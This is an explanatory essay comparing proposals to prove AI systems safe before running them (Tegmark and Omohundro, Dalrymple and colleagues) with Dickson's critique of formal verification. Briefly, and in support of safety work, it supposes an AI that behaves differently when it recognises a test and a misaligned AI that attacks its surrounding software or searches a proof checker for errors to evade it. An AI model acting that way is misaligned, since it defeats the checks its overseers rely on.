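Some researchers conclude that developers should prove powerful AI systems safe before running them. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call proof "the only path to controllable AGI" in the subtitle of *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want computers to run a powerful AI only if it comes with a proof that it meets stated safety requirements. Finding the proof may take superhuman ability, but a short program can check it, so people could let an untrusted AI write it. Where a neural network is too complex to reason about, they hope AI tools can extract what it has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

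Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a more flexible scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has a *world model* that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification. The proof might only put an upper limit on the probability of harm, but even this weaker guarantee would hold whether or not the AI recognised a test.

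Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so it guarantees something about the world only as far as its model matches the world. For the threats that worry people most, nobody has a model close to good enough. To prove that a machine will never make a harmful molecule, for example, one would need to predict what any molecule does inside a human body. Even if one knew the physical laws perfectly, one would have to measure the starting conditions in enormous detail. Dickson doubts that more capable AI will soon remove these obstacles, because much of the missing information has to come from slow physical measurements.

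The two sides disagree less about software than about the world outside it. Experience with seL4 and CompCert supports the advocates of proof when the specification is short and the system is a computer. Proof could therefore help protect the software around a misaligned AI from attack by that AI, as long as the hardware behaves as described and the proof checker withstands an AI that looks for errors in it. Lean has accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which is a reason for caution about the checker.

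Faults in aims are a harder case, because nobody has written a specification for "act in the user's interest". Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid some of this difficulty by specifying only a few outcomes to prevent, such as a power grid leaving its safe range, rather than everything people value. That works best when the AI acts through a narrow channel that engineers can model. An AI that advises people acts through a much wider channel. Its developers might prove that its answers leave the computer only through the approved connection, but the people who read those answers can still act on them in ways the proof doesn't cover.
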